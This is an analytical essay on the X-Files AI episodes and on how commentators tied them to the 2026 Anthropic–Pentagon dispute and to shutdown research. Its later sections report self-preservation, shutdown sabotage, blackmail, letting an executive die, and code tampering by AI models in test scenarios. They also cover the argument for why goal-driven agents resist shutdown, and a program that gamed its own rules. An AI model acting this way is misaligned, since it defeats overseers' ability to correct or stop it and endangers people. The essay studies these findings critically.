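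The first killing shows the change. Gelman is about to use a virus, the Kill Switch of the title, to destroy the AI he created. The AI telephones several drug dealers and two US marshals and sends them all to the diner where he is sitting, and he dies in the shootout. It gets people to do the killing, whereas the building in "Ghost in the Machine" used an electrified lock. The AI also uses a Defense Department satellite as a weapon.

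Gibson and Maddox also fixed some weak points in the earlier story. The COS takes no precautions against the virus that Wilczek writes, while the AI in "Kill Switch" spends the whole episode hunting for the virus that could destroy it. It traps Mulder in a virtual hospital where nurses threaten to amputate his limbs unless he reveals where the virus is. The relation between creator and machine is also clearer. Mooney reads "Kill Switch" as a story about a monstrous child that murders its parents, and Gelman quotes *King Lear* on thankless children shortly before he dies. The only hint of this in "Ghost in the Machine" was the "Oedipal rage" in Scully's notes.

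Critics liked it much better than "Ghost in the Machine". Paula Vitaris of *Cinefantastique* called it "a great improvement" on the earlier episode. *Reopening The X-Files* (2012), a series of reviews on Tor.com, described it as "an old story gussied up with new tech", though a decent one. Gordon had said roughly the same of his own script, so an old idea may not by itself explain the poorer reception of "Ghost in the Machine".

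The network depends on hardware somewhat more than Nairn's description suggests. The agents trace the AI to a trailer full of computers in Virginia, where Scully loads the Kill Switch, much as Mulder had loaded Wilczek's virus. Nairn stays behind to upload her mind, and the satellite destroys the trailer. The last scene shows a similar trailer in Nebraska, whose security cameras follow a boy fetching his football. The COS had come back from the virus without explanation, whereas this AI could survive because it had never depended on a single machine.

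## How the episode came to be cited in debates about AI

People who followed AI research were discussing "Ghost in the Machine" long before journalists called it a prediction. In 2001, for example, Jim Fehlinger posted *Eurisko and Paranoia TV* to the mailing list of the Extropians, who hoped that technology would greatly extend human life and intelligence. He had come across a rerun of the episode and was surprised to hear the name of Lenat's program, Eurisko. Readers of the list knew the program from the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who had called it the best existing example of a "seed AI", a program that can improve itself.

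Fehlinger filed the episode under the "building-security AI turns homicidal" formula rather than treating it as a warning. He recommended it for the dialogue and for its "paranoid hints" of what might follow if the Defense Department thought an independent genius could build an AI. A machine that fought to stay on was already a cliché to the list's readers, who had discussed "Kill Switch" the morning after its broadcast. In *X-FILES "Killswitch"*, Williams (1998) wrote that the program in that story "reacts predictably by defending itself".

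### From surveillance to prediction

In the main academic treatment, which came much later, Goody and Mackay instead read the episode as a story about surveillance. They treat the COS as a monstrous example of watching systems that increasingly act on their own. They use the sociologist David Lyon's definition of surveillance as collecting personal data in order to influence or manage the people it comes from. The COS does this to Scully when it looks up her telephone number. An advantage of this reading is that it doesn't depend on whether the machine can think, since an office system with no mind could collect the same data, and someone could misuse it.

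Goody and Mackay follow the theme to the series' last AI episode, from 2018, in which drones, a driverless taxi and household devices harass the agents after Mulder refuses to tip at an automated restaurant. The episode opens with the real story of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew within a day in 2016 because it had begun to post racist messages. Mulder concludes that "we have to be better teachers", an idea that nobody in the 1993 episode applies to the COS.

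Snellgrove, writing for the entertainment site Giant Freakin Robot, thinks the episode is terrible but credits it with predicting both the military's interest in AI and the public's divided response to it. In his reading, a chief executive wants to explore the technology, the military wants to weaponise it and a conspiracy theorist wants to destroy it. His real-world evidence is thin. He mentions an "alleged" Air Force exercise in which an AI drone turned on its operator in a simulation, but Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the officer who told that story, said in 2023 that he had misspoken and that it was a thought experiment.

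Two articles in 2026 tied the episode to current events. Fast Company's *AI companies fighting with the U.S. government over safety?* says that *The X-Files* predicted the fight in 1993. The Niagara Independent's *The X-Files was right about the threat of AI*, published in Canada on 12 May, recalls that the COS developed far beyond its original programming and killed to preserve itself, and asserts that real AI "has shown this same propensity". It sides with an expert who had urged a parliamentary committee to act quickly against the threat. The articles make separate claims, one about governments and one about machines, and the evidence for them is quite different.

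### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

According to Fast Company, the episode differs from other killer-computer stories because its "safety-minded tech CEO" faces a Defense Department that wants to use his company's AI in combat without safeguards. The obvious modern counterpart is Anthropic, which refused to let the US military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Scientific American's *How Anthropic's safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon* explains that the Pentagon wanted AI for "all lawful purposes". The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that Small Wars Journal (2026) describes as historically reserved for foreign adversaries, and Anthropic sued on 9 March 2026. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September, and its ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm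 Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Anthropic has asked for a rehearing, though, and a California court had found a parallel designation unconstitutional.

In the episode, Deep Throat tells Mulder that Wilczek has for years "thumbed his nose at any contract involving weapons applications" and calls him a "bleeding heart". In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted military AI "without ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications", which expresses a similar impatience more formally. In both cases the government responds to a refusal with pressure. But Wilczek is secretly detained and, according to Deep Throat, undergoing "hard bargaining", while Anthropic can take its complaint to court.

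The episode has no clear match for the "safety-minded tech CEO". Drake is the chief executive, and he dies on the first night. Wilczek is the founder, but he has already left with a settlement that Mulder puts at $400 million, so no company stands up to the Defense Department in the story. Snellgrove makes the same mistake. Wilczek objects to the people who want to own the machine, but he isn't especially concerned with safety, since he leaves it running after he has watched it kill.

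Unlike Anthropic, Wilczek also refuses all weapons work. In late 2024 the company made Claude available at security levels up to "secret" through the defence contractor Palantir. Scientific American cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that American forces used Claude in the January 2026 raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Anthropic wanted to keep working with the military and was arguing over two exceptions, whereas Wilczek would rather lose his invention than share it.

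A better parallel concerns who controls the machine after the military has it. The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Wilczek poses the same risk in the episode, since his virus wipes the computer that the Defense Department is trying to acquire.

### Older machines on television

*Star Trek* had shown a machine resisting shutdown 25 years earlier, in "The Ultimate Computer", so the word "predicted" wrongly suggests that the episode was early. In the *Star Trek* story, the M-5 computer fights off disconnection, mistakes a war game for a real attack and fires on other Starfleet ships. Its designer, Richard Daystrom, had copied patterns from his own mind into it. When he pleads with it to stop, the M-5 replies that it must survive so that it can protect people, which is a more interesting reason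 than the COS ever gives. Captain Kirk finally gets it to admit that it has committed murder, and it shuts itself down as punishment.

*Star Trek* also gave its computer a military customer, Starfleet, which was testing the M-5 to replace most of a warship's crew. Writers on AI policy use that episode too. A 2026 column reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC begins with it, then proposes amending the Geneva Conventions to forbid AI systems from deciding on their own to kill.

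The British series *Doctor Who* featured a computer in a tower even earlier, in the 1966 serial "The War Machines". A machine called WOTAN runs its campaign from the Post Office Tower in London and takes over people's minds by telephone, but it wants to rule, and nobody is planning to switch it off when it starts. Fehlinger compared "Ghost in the Machine" with *The Tower*, a television film about a murderous building, also from 1993.

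The quarrel over ownership remains fairly distinctive. Daystrom is eager for Starfleet to adopt the M-5, whereas Wilczek goes to prison to keep the COS from the Defense Department. Fast Company is right to single out this conflict, though it mistakenly gives Wilczek a more senior job. The episode borrowed its killer computer from earlier fiction, and commentators in 2026 still cited better-known versions. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) connects Anthropic's laboratory results to the Pentagon's demands and warns of a "Terminator-style scenario". Its writer complains that people used to dismiss such warnings as science fiction.

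### Instinct and goals

Mulder attributes the killings to an instinct that all sentient beings share. AI researchers usually give a different reason why a machine might resist shutdown, which is that it can't achieve its goal once it is switched off. Steve Omohundro set out this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the computer scientist Stuart Russell later popularised it with the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. Suppose the robot has a 95 percent chance of bringing the coffee if it stays on, and no chance if someone switches it off on the way. If it considers only the coffee, it does better by blocking the switch, even if it has no fear of death and no awareness that it exists. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal that takes time to reach, including managing an office building.

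The argument is weaker for a machine with several goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may also value what people want. If the robot values obeying its owner more than getting the coffee, it should let itself be switched off, so the conclusion depends on everything the machine values and how much.

Some goals even favour shutdown. In a 1997 essay that Fehlinger quotes, Lenat recalled leaving his program Eurisko to run overnight and often finding it "dead" in the morning. It had changed its own rules so that avoiding errors mattered as much as making discoveries, and it could avoid errors by doing nothing. Lenat had to forbid this with a rule the program couldn't alter. The episode's fictional company is also called Eurisko, but its system kills to avoid being shut down.

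### The shutdown experiments

Experiments offer some support for the Niagara Independent's "propensity." In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers gave AI models fictional company emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Models from several developers threatened to expose him, and Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96 percent of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. Another simulation closely resembles Drake's murder. An executive who planned to replace the model was trapped in a server room where the heat and lack of oxygen would kill him. The model could cancel the automatic call for help, and most of the models did so in at least some runs. No one was in danger, and the researchers had designed the scenario to make a harmful choice tempting.

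Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran a simpler test in 2025. It gave models maths problems, warned them that they would shut down partway through and told them to allow it. TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts* reports that OpenAI's codex-mini interfered with the shutdown in 12 of 100 runs and its o3 model in 7, while the Claude, Gemini and Grok models always complied. In a larger study of thirteen models, three resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs. An explicit instruction to comply cut the rate to 2 percent or less for two of the three, but only to 72 percent for the third, Grok 4.

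Thorstad accepts that these models resisted shutdown but doubts that this is much evidence of catastrophic risk, because the test involved one harmless task and most of the resistance came from one model. He also cites researchers at Google DeepMind who eliminated the resistance in three leading models by making the instructions clearer. The resistance also disappeared when they explained to the models that they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them, and that they would be wiped. A machine with the self-preservation instinct Mulder describes should have resisted harder on hearing this, just as the COS killed Drake over similar news.

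Anthropic says that no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the original test. It adds that training on examples close to a test can improve the score without improving behaviour elsewhere, and that its audits can't yet rule out catastrophic action. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for other failures in simulations and found models from several companies that secretly altered code or helped to conceal fraud.

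On 11 May 2026, The Next Web (2026) reported that Anthropic blamed the blackmail on "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) quotes the company's researchers naming science fiction stories in particular. If the researchers are right, stories like "Ghost in the Machine", which now seem prophetic, helped teach real models the behaviour they depict, though nobody has traced any of it to this episode. As part of its remedy, Anthropic experimented with training a model on documents about the character it wanted Claude to have, together with stories about AIs that behave well, and the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent.
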